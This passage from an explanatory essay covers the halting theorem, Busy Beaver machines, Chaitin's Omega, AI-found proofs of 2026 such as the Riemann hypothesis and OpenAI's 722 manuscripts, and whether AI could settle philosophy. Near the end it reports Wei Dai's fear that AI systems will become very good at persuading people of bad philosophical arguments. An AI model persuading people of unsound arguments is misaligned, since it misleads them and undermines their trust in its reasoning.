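Researchers have also built small machines for well-known conjectures. In *Three announcements* (2016), Aaronson reported that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and O'Rear had made a 744-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. This 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed is equivalent to a statement that a program can check for each whole number in turn, so a machine can search for a failure. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a version with 120 states, and in October Google DeepMind found one with 95.

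The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that none of these machines ever stops. The table sets the 95-state machine among others from BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*:

| States | The machine stops only if | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Antihydra's counter reaches −1 | nobody knows |
| 14 | some power of 2 above 256 has no digit 2 in base 3 | nobody knows |
| 21 | Goldbach's conjecture is false | nobody knows |
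| 90 | Fermat's Last Theorem is false | no (proved in 1994) |
| 95 | the Riemann hypothesis is false | no (proved in 2026) |
| 192 | New Foundations is inconsistent | no |
| 215 | ZFC is inconsistent | not if ZFC is consistent |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. Mathematicians have settled the 90-state and 95-state machines, while those with 6, 14 and 21 states are still open. The 14-state machine tests Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 greater than 256 has at least one digit 2 when written in base 3 (256 itself is 100111).

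Proving the value of BB(95) is at least as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but since November 2026 this has not been a reason to think that BB(95) is out of reach. Reasons of this sort last only while the conjecture is open. The 215-state machine gives a permanent reason, though it applies only to proofs in ZFC.

### Chaitin's Omega

The Busy Beaver numbers encode the answers to halting questions, but they are enormous. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a more compact encoding, a single number between 0 and 1. His lecture notes, *From Philosophy to Program Size*, first introduce a simpler number, whose Nth binary digit is 1 if the Nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

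That number uses more digits than it needs. Its first 1,000 digits record whether each of 1,000 programs halts, but ten digits are enough to write down how many of them halt. As in the proof about optimal machines, that count settles all 1,000 cases.

Chaitin's number, Ω (Omega), extends this trick to programs of every length at once. It is defined for a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. If you toss a coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program, Ω is the probability that you get a program that halts. A program of k bits comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ, so Ω is the sum of 1/2ᵏ over all the programs that halt.

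The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. If the first three digits are 101, for example, Ω lies between 5/8 and 6/8.

1. Run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time. Whenever a program of k bits halts, add 1/2ᵏ to a running total.
2. The total climbs towards Ω, so at some point it passes 5/8.
3. If a program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 1/8 and push the total above 6/8. But the total can never exceed Ω, which is less than 6/8.
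4. So every program of up to three bits that is still running at that point will run forever.

In a language where the Goldbach search takes 3,484 bits, the first 3,484 digits of Ω would settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other question that fits into a program of that length. Step 2 would take an absurdly long but finite time.

Ω therefore can't be compressed, for the same reason that the count of halting programs can't. If a program much shorter than n bits could print the first n digits of Ω, a program of fewer than n bits could use them to print a text that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

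This puts a strict limit on what a sound theory T can prove about Ω:

1. Suppose T proves the values of m different digits of Ω. Write a program that goes through T's theorems until it has found them.
2. Let N be the position of the last of these digits. Supply the other N − m digits up to that position as data. The program can now print the first N digits.
3. The program and its data together take N − m bits, plus the length of the program itself.
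4. Since the first N digits can't be compressed, this total can't be much less than N. So m can't be much more than the length of the program.

The program consists mainly of a description of the theory T, so T can establish roughly as many digits of Ω as there are bits in its axioms and rules. Judging from the 215-state machine, ZFC can establish at most a few thousand digits in an economical language. This limit depends on the language, and Robert Solovay constructed a language for which ZFC, if it is sound, cannot establish even the first digit.

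Stronger axioms help far less with Ω than with consistency. One short axiom, "ZFC is consistent", settles whether the 215-state machine halts. But to establish another thousand binary digits of Ω, a theory needs axioms containing about a thousand more bits of information.

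## What AI has settled in mathematics, and what that shows

A machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC interests mainly logicians. Most mathematicians work on questions about primes, shapes or equations, and the halting theorem doesn't show whether any of these is undecidable in ZFC. During 2026, AI systems attempted thousands of such questions and settled a few hundred, including one that had been open for more than 150 years.

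### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to referee by reading. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

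1. The statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. The library, Mathlib, already contained a formal version that specialists had vetted, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not merely a similar one. Two comparison tools confirmed the match with Mathlib's version.
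4. Every step follows. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes set theory, and by Gödel's second theorem any such guarantee must assume something outside the checker's own logic.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Proving the hypothesis therefore never required a new axiom, though nobody could have ruled that out during the 167 years when every attempt failed.

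On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. So the first proof someone finds may be hundreds of times longer than necessary.

Understanding of the proof has come more slowly than certainty that it is correct. The November draft of Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen intermediate claims as given. Machine omniscience, as defined for the argument that no machine could settle everything, requires only correct answers, so by that standard the mathematical question is settled.

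### About 4,000 open problems

One success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results on open problems, all with Lean proofs, and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company acknowledged failing on other problems but did not disclose how many. In September it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and Computational Complexity reported that the solution was also fully formulated in Lean.

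With its October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

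*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372. OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Most of the others establish a general claim, which no search through cases could have done.

Some of the manuscripts were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one paper also broke a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

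None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but about 45% of the manuscripts did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading such claims, warns that code may compile without proving what a reader expects. For example, one can write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3". Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

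Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not promised that it would. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

### Why the other problems are still open

The model reported no progress on about 3,600 problems. It is tempting to read this as a first measurement of the limit, but at least three different things could lie behind a failure:

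| Why a problem stays open | How we could find out |
|---|---|
| Nobody has yet had the right idea | Someone has it and settles the problem |
| A proof exists, but every proof is too long to find or write down | Someone proves a lower limit on the length |
| The current axioms don't settle it | Someone proves this, as Gödel and Cohen did for the continuum hypothesis |

A failed attempt looks the same in all three cases, so only a theorem about a particular problem can show which case applies to it.

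Testing models on problems with known solutions removes the ambiguity. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described attempts on ten research problems whose authors had already found solutions, though at least a couple had been open for years before that. If a model fails on one of these, the reason can't be that the axioms leave the problem undecided. Such a test can measure how good a model is at finding proofs that exist, but not how many open problems have one.

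The run does show that the usual methods could solve at least about 6% of its problems. The true share is surely higher, because three hours is not long and other systems have since solved harder problems with more effort and more human guidance. The Riemann hypothesis was still open on 6 October.

It is less clear how far this extends to mathematics in general, because open problems aren't a random sample of mathematical questions. Mathematicians tend to publish problems they think somebody could solve, which makes the limit look further away than it may be. Researchers found Antihydra, the six-state machine whose halting nobody has been able to decide, by going through every small machine in turn rather than by picking promising ones. On the other hand, a list of open problems leaves out those already solved, which biases it the other way. The 2026 results therefore can't show how often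 the questions people pose need new axioms.

### A settled question from an undecidable class

Someone can prove the answer to a question even if the question belongs to an undecidable class. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is an example. It was the claim that any space that can be continuously deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, and back, also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers, dated 4 December, that disprove it. Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample, and the papers go on to construct infinitely many.

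This is closely related to the halting problem. One can cut a four-dimensional space of this kind into finitely many simple pieces and record the result as a finite list. Two such spaces are smoothly equivalent if and only if some finite series of standard moves turns one list into the other. A program can try every such series on the list for OpenAI's space and halt if it reaches a list for the ordinary sphere. Proving that the space is a counterexample therefore means proving that this program never halts.

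In 1958 the Soviet mathematician A. A. Markov proved that no program can decide, for every pair of four-dimensional spaces, whether the two match. His theorem still stands, and it does not imply that this particular pair was beyond proof.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Some questions are decidable but hopeless in practice. For example, a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by checking every text up to that length, but with 50 different symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ such texts.

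On 20 March 1956, Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that determines whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of at most n symbols. He asked how fast its running time must grow as n increases. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel thought, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, even though the decision problem is unsolvable. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the question any longer.

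Gödel thought such a machine quite possible. His question is now a version of *P versus NP*, the main open problem of theoretical computer science. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows like some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class whose proposed solutions a program can check that quickly. A proof of n symbols is quick to check, so finding one is an NP problem. It is also as hard as any other. The standard example of a hardest problem in NP is *satisfiability*, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of several unknowns meets a given list of conditions, such as "x is true or y is false". A fast method for Gödel's problem would solve it:

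1. Turn the conditions into a formula of logic: "If a and b are two different objects, one can choose an object for each unknown so that all the conditions hold." Here "x is true" becomes "x is a", and "x is false" becomes "x is not a".
2. If some choice meets all the conditions, the formula has a short proof, which names the choice and checks the conditions one by one.
3. If no choice does, the formula is not valid, so it has no proof of any length.
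4. So whoever can quickly tell whether the formula has a short proof can quickly tell whether the conditions are satisfiable.

If P equals NP, a program can find proofs in a number of steps that grows like a power of their length, though that power might be too high for the program to be useful. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists expect, no program can do this for every formula, but one could still do it for most formulas that people care about. The systems that found the proofs of 2026 are not guaranteed to find a short proof whenever one exists.

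Formal proofs once seemed possible only in principle. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. AI has made such proofs practical, but checking them still takes computing resources. Xena describes a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, generated by Anthropic, that exhausted the memory of an ordinary machine and compiled only on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

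### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Even a perfect search for short proofs would miss some provable statements, because a short theorem can need an extremely long proof. Undecidability makes this inevitable:

1. Suppose that some computable function f limits the length of proofs in ZFC, so that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
2. Then a program could decide whether any statement of n symbols is a theorem. It would check all texts of up to f(n) symbols and answer "no" if none was a proof.
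3. If ZFC is consistent, no program can decide this. So there is no such function.

If f(n) is a tower of n tens, for example, then ZFC has a theorem of some length n whose shortest proof is longer than f(n).

We can write down a specific example by adapting Gödel's construction. Let S be the sentence "S has no proof in ZFC of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a proof, verifying that proof within ZFC would prove S false, so ZFC would be inconsistent. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, S is therefore true. S is also provable in ZFC, by checking that no text of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of S. But because S is true, any proof of it in ZFC has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

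If we add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, the argument in the last paragraph becomes a proof of S about a page long. A machine that works only in ZFC could never prove S, however long it ran, but a much slower machine with the extra axiom could do so easily. Sentences like S are artificial, and nobody knows whether any famous open problem resembles them.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

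Before October 2026, complexity theorists widely accepted a limit on feasible computation for *3-SAT*, the version of satisfiability in which each condition mentions three unknowns. Trying every choice for n unknowns takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.307ⁿ, which for 100 unknowns means about 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰. Since 2005, each improvement had changed only the fourth decimal place of the base or a later one.

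According to the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, progress of this kind had to stop at some base greater than 1. Researchers used this assumption, or a stronger version of it, to argue that many other problems had no algorithms substantially faster than the known ones.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis that its AI had found, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. For any constant c greater than 1, even 1.001, the new running time falls below cⁿ once n is large enough. It may still grow faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open. Arguments that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, although the problems they concerned may still be hard.

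The halting theorem cannot be overturned in the same way, because it has a proof. The evidence for the hypothesis was only that many able people had looked for a faster algorithm and found none, so a better search could overturn it, and one did. If a company announced a universal halting predictor, anyone could use the proof of the halting theorem to build a program on which the predictor fails.

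The proof assumes nothing about how the predictor works, so it covers neural networks as well as lists of rules. Proving anything comparable about the speed of algorithms is very hard, because a proof that no algorithm for a problem is fast must also cover algorithms that nobody has thought of. In 2025 a journal published an article that claimed to prove that P is not equal to NP. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, replied that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for satisfiability and fell far short of a proof.

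The diagonal argument also proves some limits on speed. For every time limit, some problems can be solved only with substantially more time. But the plain form of the argument can't settle P versus NP. Like the proof of the halting theorem, it would work equally well if all programs could consult the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so an argument that works for every oracle cannot prove either answer.

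### Predicting whether ordinary programs stop

Programmers have a practical reason to care about halting, since a program that loops forever may freeze a device. They can use tools called *termination provers*, which may output "unknown". These look for a quantity that shrinks at every round of a loop and can't shrink forever. If that fails, they may look for inputs that keep the loop going. Here are three loops on whole numbers, where "x % y" is the remainder when x is divided by y:

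| Loop | Does it always stop? |
|---|---|
| `while y > 0: x, y = y, x % y` | Yes, because y gets smaller each round and the loop ends once it reaches 0 |
| `while x != 0: x = x - 2` | No, it runs forever if x starts as an odd or a negative number |
| `while n > 1: n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1` | Nobody knows, because this is the Collatz conjecture |

The first loop is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. Most loops in everyday software stop for equally simple reasons, so the same few kinds of argument can prove that many of them stop, but these arguments don't help with the third loop.

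Tools of this kind compete each year in SV-COMP, a software verification competition with a category for termination. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests leading language models on the 2025 tasks from that category. For each program, a model has to predict whether it halts on all inputs, which is a level harder than deciding whether it halts on one given input.

The test also involves proofs that a machine can check. For a program that may run forever, the competition's format describes an endless run with a graph of program states and the steps between them. The researchers suggest a simpler alternative, a condition on the inputs under which the program never stops. For the second loop in the table, the condition would be "x is odd or negative".

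An unreliable language model is still useful if its answers can be checked. It can guess a shrinking quantity that would show a program halts, or an endless run that would show it doesn't, and a much simpler program can check the guess. If the checker is sound, any guess it accepts is right. The halting theorem implies that for any such pair of guesser and checker, some programs will never get an accepted answer.

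## Whether the limit reaches philosophical questions

The last step of the argument against machine omniscience extends it from mathematics to philosophy, and relies on cases like the debt that falls due on the day a program halts. A more detailed case involves a prisoner and a robot guard.

### The guard and the engineer

In the *trolley problem*, a puzzle in ethics, someone must choose which people a runaway trolley will hit. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) adapts the problem so that one choice is clearly right. An engineer with a villainous past has written the control software for a railway switch and hands over the full source code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train towards people working on the track, and release her otherwise. The code alone determines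 which choice is right, and the robot has unlimited time to decide.

The engineer also promises that her software responds quickly to every signal, so that none of its runs can go on forever. This doesn't help the robot:

1. Take any program p and input x. Write switch software that, when it receives a signal of n bits, runs p on x for n steps.
2. If p halts within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it sends the train down the empty track.
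3. The software responds quickly to every signal, because it never simulates more than n steps.
4. Some signal leads to an accident if and only if p halts on x.
5. So a robot that judged every engineer correctly could decide every halting question.

The robot can catch every guilty engineer by trying all signals in turn, since it will eventually reach a dangerous one, but it may hold innocent engineers forever. If it instead releases everyone immediately and rearrests an engineer when it finds a dangerous signal, it works like a trial-and-error machine. Its last decision about each engineer is always right, but the accident may happen before the rearrest.

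Englert and colleagues recommend that the makers of autonomous machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software does what it should. A guard who insisted on such a proof would never release a dangerous engineer. But in any sound theory, some harmless switch software cannot be proved harmless. Englert and colleagues don't claim that a human guard would do better, and they allow that such cases may be rare and contrived.

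*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that a machine that works out its own moral commitments from experience can't be a moral agent. The paper holds that a moral agent must be able to make new decisions in all scenarios, and that such a machine can't always tell whether an action is consistent with its commitments. By that standard, people aren't moral agents either unless they can do something that no program can, and Lucas and Penrose did not manage to prove that they can.

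Englert and colleagues' robot guard case shows nothing about ethics in particular. They stipulate the moral principle, and what the robot can't determine is a fact about software. The same construction works in any subject. If a cook must serve the soup if and only if a given program never halts, no program can make the right decision in every such case.

It is also debatable whether the guard's duty depends on the unknown fact. Many moral philosophers distinguish the act that would turn out best from the act a person ought to choose on the available evidence. If the guard's duty is to do the second, the guard has to decide how long it is permissible to hold someone on a suspicion that can't be confirmed. That is a serious moral question, and answering it doesn't require knowing whether the program halts.

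### Predicting one's own decision

The halting theorem may bear more directly on free will. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) assumes that a decider's choices obey the laws of physics and that a Turing machine could in principle simulate those laws. A method that could always tell whether a decider will answer yes, answer no or never decide would then solve the halting problem. So there is no such method, and deciders can't always know in advance what they will decide.

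People rarely deliberate forever, so Lloyd also proves a version with a deadline, where failing to answer in time counts as "no". Suppose a method could predict, within T steps, what any decider will answer by a deadline of T steps. A contrary decider could run the method on herself and then give the opposite answer, so the method would be wrong about her. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision.

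Lloyd thinks this explains why we feel free. Even in a world where the past determines everything, we usually have to think a decision through before we know what it is. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes him as concluding that no decider can know her decision beforehand "in general", which allows exceptions. You and your friends may already know that you will order coffee, for example. The theorem also concerns the number of steps in a computation rather than the time they take. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates your brain faster than the brain runs and gives you your decision before you have reached it.

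Philosophers mostly argue about whether a choice can be free if earlier events fixed it, which is a different question. Lloyd says he isn't trying to resolve it. Someone who thinks such choices are never free can accept both of his theorems and reply that we merely fail to foresee what was fixed all along.

### Is there a set of all truths?

The philosopher Patrick Grim has an argument against omniscience that would apply to a god as much as to a computer. He published it in 1988 and restated it in an exchange with a critic, Plantinga and Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*. Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, gives a compact version that relies on Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. With the proof of that theorem written out, it runs as follows:

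1. Suppose there is a set T of all truths.
2. Pick one truth, such as "1 + 1 = 2". For every set S of truths, either it is true that this truth belongs to S or it is true that it doesn't. So there is a truth about each S, and different sets have different truths about them.
3. Let D contain every truth of this kind that does not belong to the set it is about.
4. Consider the truth about D. If it belongs to D, then by the definition of D it doesn't. If it doesn't belong to D, then by the same definition it does.
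5. This is a contradiction, so there is no set of all truths.

Grim infers that no being could know everything. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, follows Plantinga in calling the argument self-referentially incoherent. The worry is that concluding there is no totality of truths requires making claims about all truths. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that "truth" doesn't sort the world into separate items as "chair" does, so the lack of a set of truths doesn't rule out omniscience.

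Set theory suggests that someone might be able to know every truth although the truths don't form a set. ZFC proves that there is no set of all sets, yet its axioms make claims about every set. In *The Being That Knew Too Much*, Grim concedes that the argument against omniscience from the lack of a set of all truths has "a more complicated status" than three others that he still considers conclusive.

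Whether or not the argument works against a god, it isn't a problem for a machine that answers questions. Questions are finite texts, but most infinite sets of truths have no finite description, so nobody could type in a question about them. Tarski's theorem is a much better reason to doubt machine omniscience, because it concerns statements of arithmetic that people can write down.

### The classic questions are few

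People who doubt that a machine could settle philosophy are usually thinking of a few old questions rather than of switch software or sets of truths. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, lists five: how the mind relates to the body, how we know about the external world, what the fundamental principles of morality are, whether there is a god, and whether we have free will. He expects any philosopher could easily name about ten.

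If these questions have right answers, some program prints all of them, just as some program prints the right answer about Goldbach's conjecture. So undecidability can't be why the questions are hard. We can know a principle without being able to apply it in every case, as the robot guard does, so answering a question about the principles of morality doesn't require answering infinitely many questions about particular acts.

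Camacho, who wrote about Smullyan and Leibniz, raises a different objection. Gödel's proof constructs a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved". Camacho finds no sign that Leibniz ever meant his symbols to describe themselves, so a machine that failed on such a sentence could still do everything Leibniz wanted. Smullyan himself admitted that Leibniz's hope was too vague to refute strictly. Camacho's objection is fair for that one sentence, but it doesn't answer the halting theorem, which also covers questions without self-reference, such as whether an equation has a whole-number solution.

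Camacho adds that Leibniz's own hopes faded. In 1671 Leibniz told a German duke that his art of combining concepts had led him to a calculating machine, a diving suit and a way of finding longitude at sea, a problem John Harrison's clocks solved only many years later. By 1685 he was calling the book that introduced the art the work of a youth and an apprentice, though he still boasted that numbers could represent all sorts of truths. The art does not appear in the main philosophical works of his last years, such as the *Monadology* of 1714.

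But Leibniz hadn't given up entirely. In January 1714 he wrote to the French courtier Nicolas Rémond that if he were younger or less distracted, or had talented young people to help him, he would hope to produce a general notation that reduced all truths of reason to a kind of calculation.

### Premises that anyone can reject

If undecidability doesn't explain why the classic questions are still open, something else must. Chalmers compares the 23 problems that Hilbert posed in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's, and had come close on almost none. The gap has since grown, because the Riemann hypothesis was on Hilbert's list.

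Chalmers attributes the difference to premises. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly all of them accept and prove surprising conclusions from them. Philosophers also argue carefully, but their interesting conclusions almost always depend on a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much else. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can work backwards to the premise responsible and reject it.

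Free will is a good example. Each of these three claims is plausible, but they can't all be true. The percentages come from a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking tradition, which about 47% of the roughly 2,000 recipients answered:

| Claim | Who rejects it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier events fix every choice we make | Libertarians about free will | 14% |
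| A choice that earlier events fixed is not free | Compatibilists | 59% |
| Some of our choices are free | Those who deny free will | 12% |

The remaining 15% gave other answers. A proof checker such as Lean can instantly confirm that the three claims are inconsistent, but everyone in the table already agrees on that. They disagree about which claim to drop. If each group's views were written as axioms, an AI system could correctly derive thousands of theorems from each list without settling the dispute.

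The continuum hypothesis is similar, since the accepted axioms don't settle it and mathematicians disagree about whether new ones could. Such cases are rare in mathematics, but on 23 of the survey's 30 questions about philosophy, the most popular view had less than 60% support.

Part of the explanation may be that questions leave philosophy once someone finds a decisive way to answer them. Physics, psychology and linguistics all began as parts of philosophy, so the questions still in philosophy are those without such a method. Chalmers accepts this but finds it incomplete, because psychology became a separate science without settling how the mind relates to the body. He considers six other explanations, including professional incentives and the limits of human psychology, and thinks each may be partly right, but he doesn't think they explain what is distinctive about philosophical questions.

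### Debates without a last round

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) uses computational complexity to describe the difference between mathematics and philosophy. Dai compares mathematics to NP because a proof ends the debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing mistakes. In philosophy, people answer an argument with an objection, then a reply, then another objection. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every philosophical question.

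Philosophical debate resembles the levels of arithmetical statements, in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Establishing a philosophical thesis would require an argument such that for every objection there is a reply, for every further objection there is a further reply, and so on. Each level of arithmetical statements has a fixed number of alternations, but nobody can say how many a philosophical debate needs.

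Dai also compares philosophy to a machine that may change its earlier output, like Putnam's trial-and-error machines, so an observer cannot tell when it has reached its final answer. This comparison makes philosophy look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be. We can prove that the trial-and-error machine for the halting problem eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody has proved that philosophers will ever stop changing their minds, or that they would be right if they did. Chalmers sees a slow drift towards a few views, such as atheism, but points out that a theist would count this as a step backwards.

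It is also hard to train a machine to find right answers without a test for them. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai recalls that early image generators often drew hands with six fingers. Anyone can recognise a bad hand at a glance, so developers could measure their progress, and image generators now draw hands much better. Good philosophy, by contrast, is scarce in the training data, there is no quick way to produce more of it, and people disagree about which examples are good.

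An AI system can produce philosophical arguments as quickly as it can guess at proofs. A checker can discard arguments whose conclusions don't follow from their premises, but it has no way to discard those with false premises.

### Testing methods instead of answers

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that we generally can't verify answers in philosophy, but still gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Humans already seem to know some things that nobody can check directly, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago already looking old.

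One of the post's proposals is to train AI philosophers in stages. Good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write, so human philosophers could train AI systems slightly better than themselves, which could then judge the next generation, and so on. The judges would assess the skill of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant, for whom some acts are wrong whatever their results, might be exactly as skilful as an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by the well-being they produce. The process could then lead to either view. According to a summary of a Forethought podcast episode, the interviewer doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

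The other main proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build many AI systems with different habits of reasoning. Some might trust intuitions more, for example, and others care more about simplicity. Developers would test all the systems on questions whose answers people can check, such as theorems and forecasts, and then trust the most successful ones on philosophy.

Mathematicians sometimes argue in a similar way. The case for projective determinacy, for example, rests partly on consequences that they could check. But two systems might do equally well on every theorem and forecast and differ only in how much weight they give to moral intuitions. Their scores on checkable questions would then give no reason to trust one over the other about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this risk and suggests relying mainly on answers that very different systems share.

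### What "settled" would have to mean

For a machine to settle a philosophical question in the sense in which checkers settled the Riemann hypothesis, four conditions would have to hold:

1. The people who disagree are asking the same question.
2. The question has a right answer.
3. The answer follows from premises that they all accept, or that they have an agreed method of choosing.
4. They can recognise a correct answer when the machine produces one.

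Some philosophers think that people debating the same topic are not all asking the same question. Chalmers thinks that many debates about free will are partly verbal, because people use "free" in different senses and each is right in their own sense. He adds that a real disagreement often remains once everyone has explained their terms.

Anti-realists deny that philosophical questions always have a right answer. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view about ethics but finds it implausible for philosophy as a whole. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), some philosophers who worry about the lack of progress now hold that philosophical questions don't have true or false answers. If so, even the trivial program that prints a fixed list of right answers doesn't exist, because there are no right answers for it to print or for any machine to fail to find.

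The philosopher Burton Dreben doubted that philosophers could agree on premises. He once told Chalmers that "great philosophers don't argue". According to John Rawls, Dreben held that no argument can convert one philosopher to another's metaphysics, because each starts from different "data".

Chalmers is more hopeful. He thinks someone who knew all the fundamental facts about nature and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including philosophical truths. No computer could reason ideally in this sense, since it would have to reach every truth of arithmetic. But a computer might still answer any particular philosophical question.

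Even if a computer answered a philosophical question, people might not recognise the answer. The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think that humans aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers isn't convinced, but he notes that if they are right, more intelligent artificial beings might succeed. Recognising a correct answer would not be a problem in mathematics, because simple programs can check a proof that no human could referee.

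Philosophy has no such programs, so people would have to judge arguments they couldn't understand. In forum comments, Dai looks for an account of how to reason about philosophical topics that is so convincing that everyone agrees with it. But agreement alone wouldn't show that the account was right, and Dai also fears that AI systems will become very good at persuading people of bad philosophical arguments.

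Finally, some philosophers doubt that a machine's answer would be worth having, even if correct. Most mathematicians who now believe the Riemann hypothesis rely on the checkers and haven't followed the proof. But *Are Philosophers Absurd?* describes persistent scepticism about relying on experts to settle one's philosophical beliefs.

In August 2026 Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, criticised fellow philosophers who ask whether anyone would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, as long as it worked. The post objects to the idea that a philosopher's job is to accumulate important truths by whatever means. On this view, even if a machine printed the right answer to every question on Chalmers's list, people would still have to think the questions through for themselves.

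## What follows for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Writers have drawn three conclusions about it from the halting theorem and related results, and each needs a further premise:

| Conclusion | Further premise |
|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | General intelligence includes the ability to answer every question in some undecidable class |
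| Machines can't get far ahead of people | People are already close to the limits that bind machines |
| Nobody can verify what an AI will do | A useful verifier has to work for every possible program |

The halting theorem supplies none of these premises, so each needs support from somewhere else.

### Does general intelligence mean solving every problem?

People sometimes define AGI as a system that can solve any problem. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this definition is either impossible to meet or empty. Without restrictions, "any problem" includes every halting question, and no algorithm can answer them all. If we restrict the problems until some system can solve all of them, "universal problem solver" only means a system that is competent within those limits.

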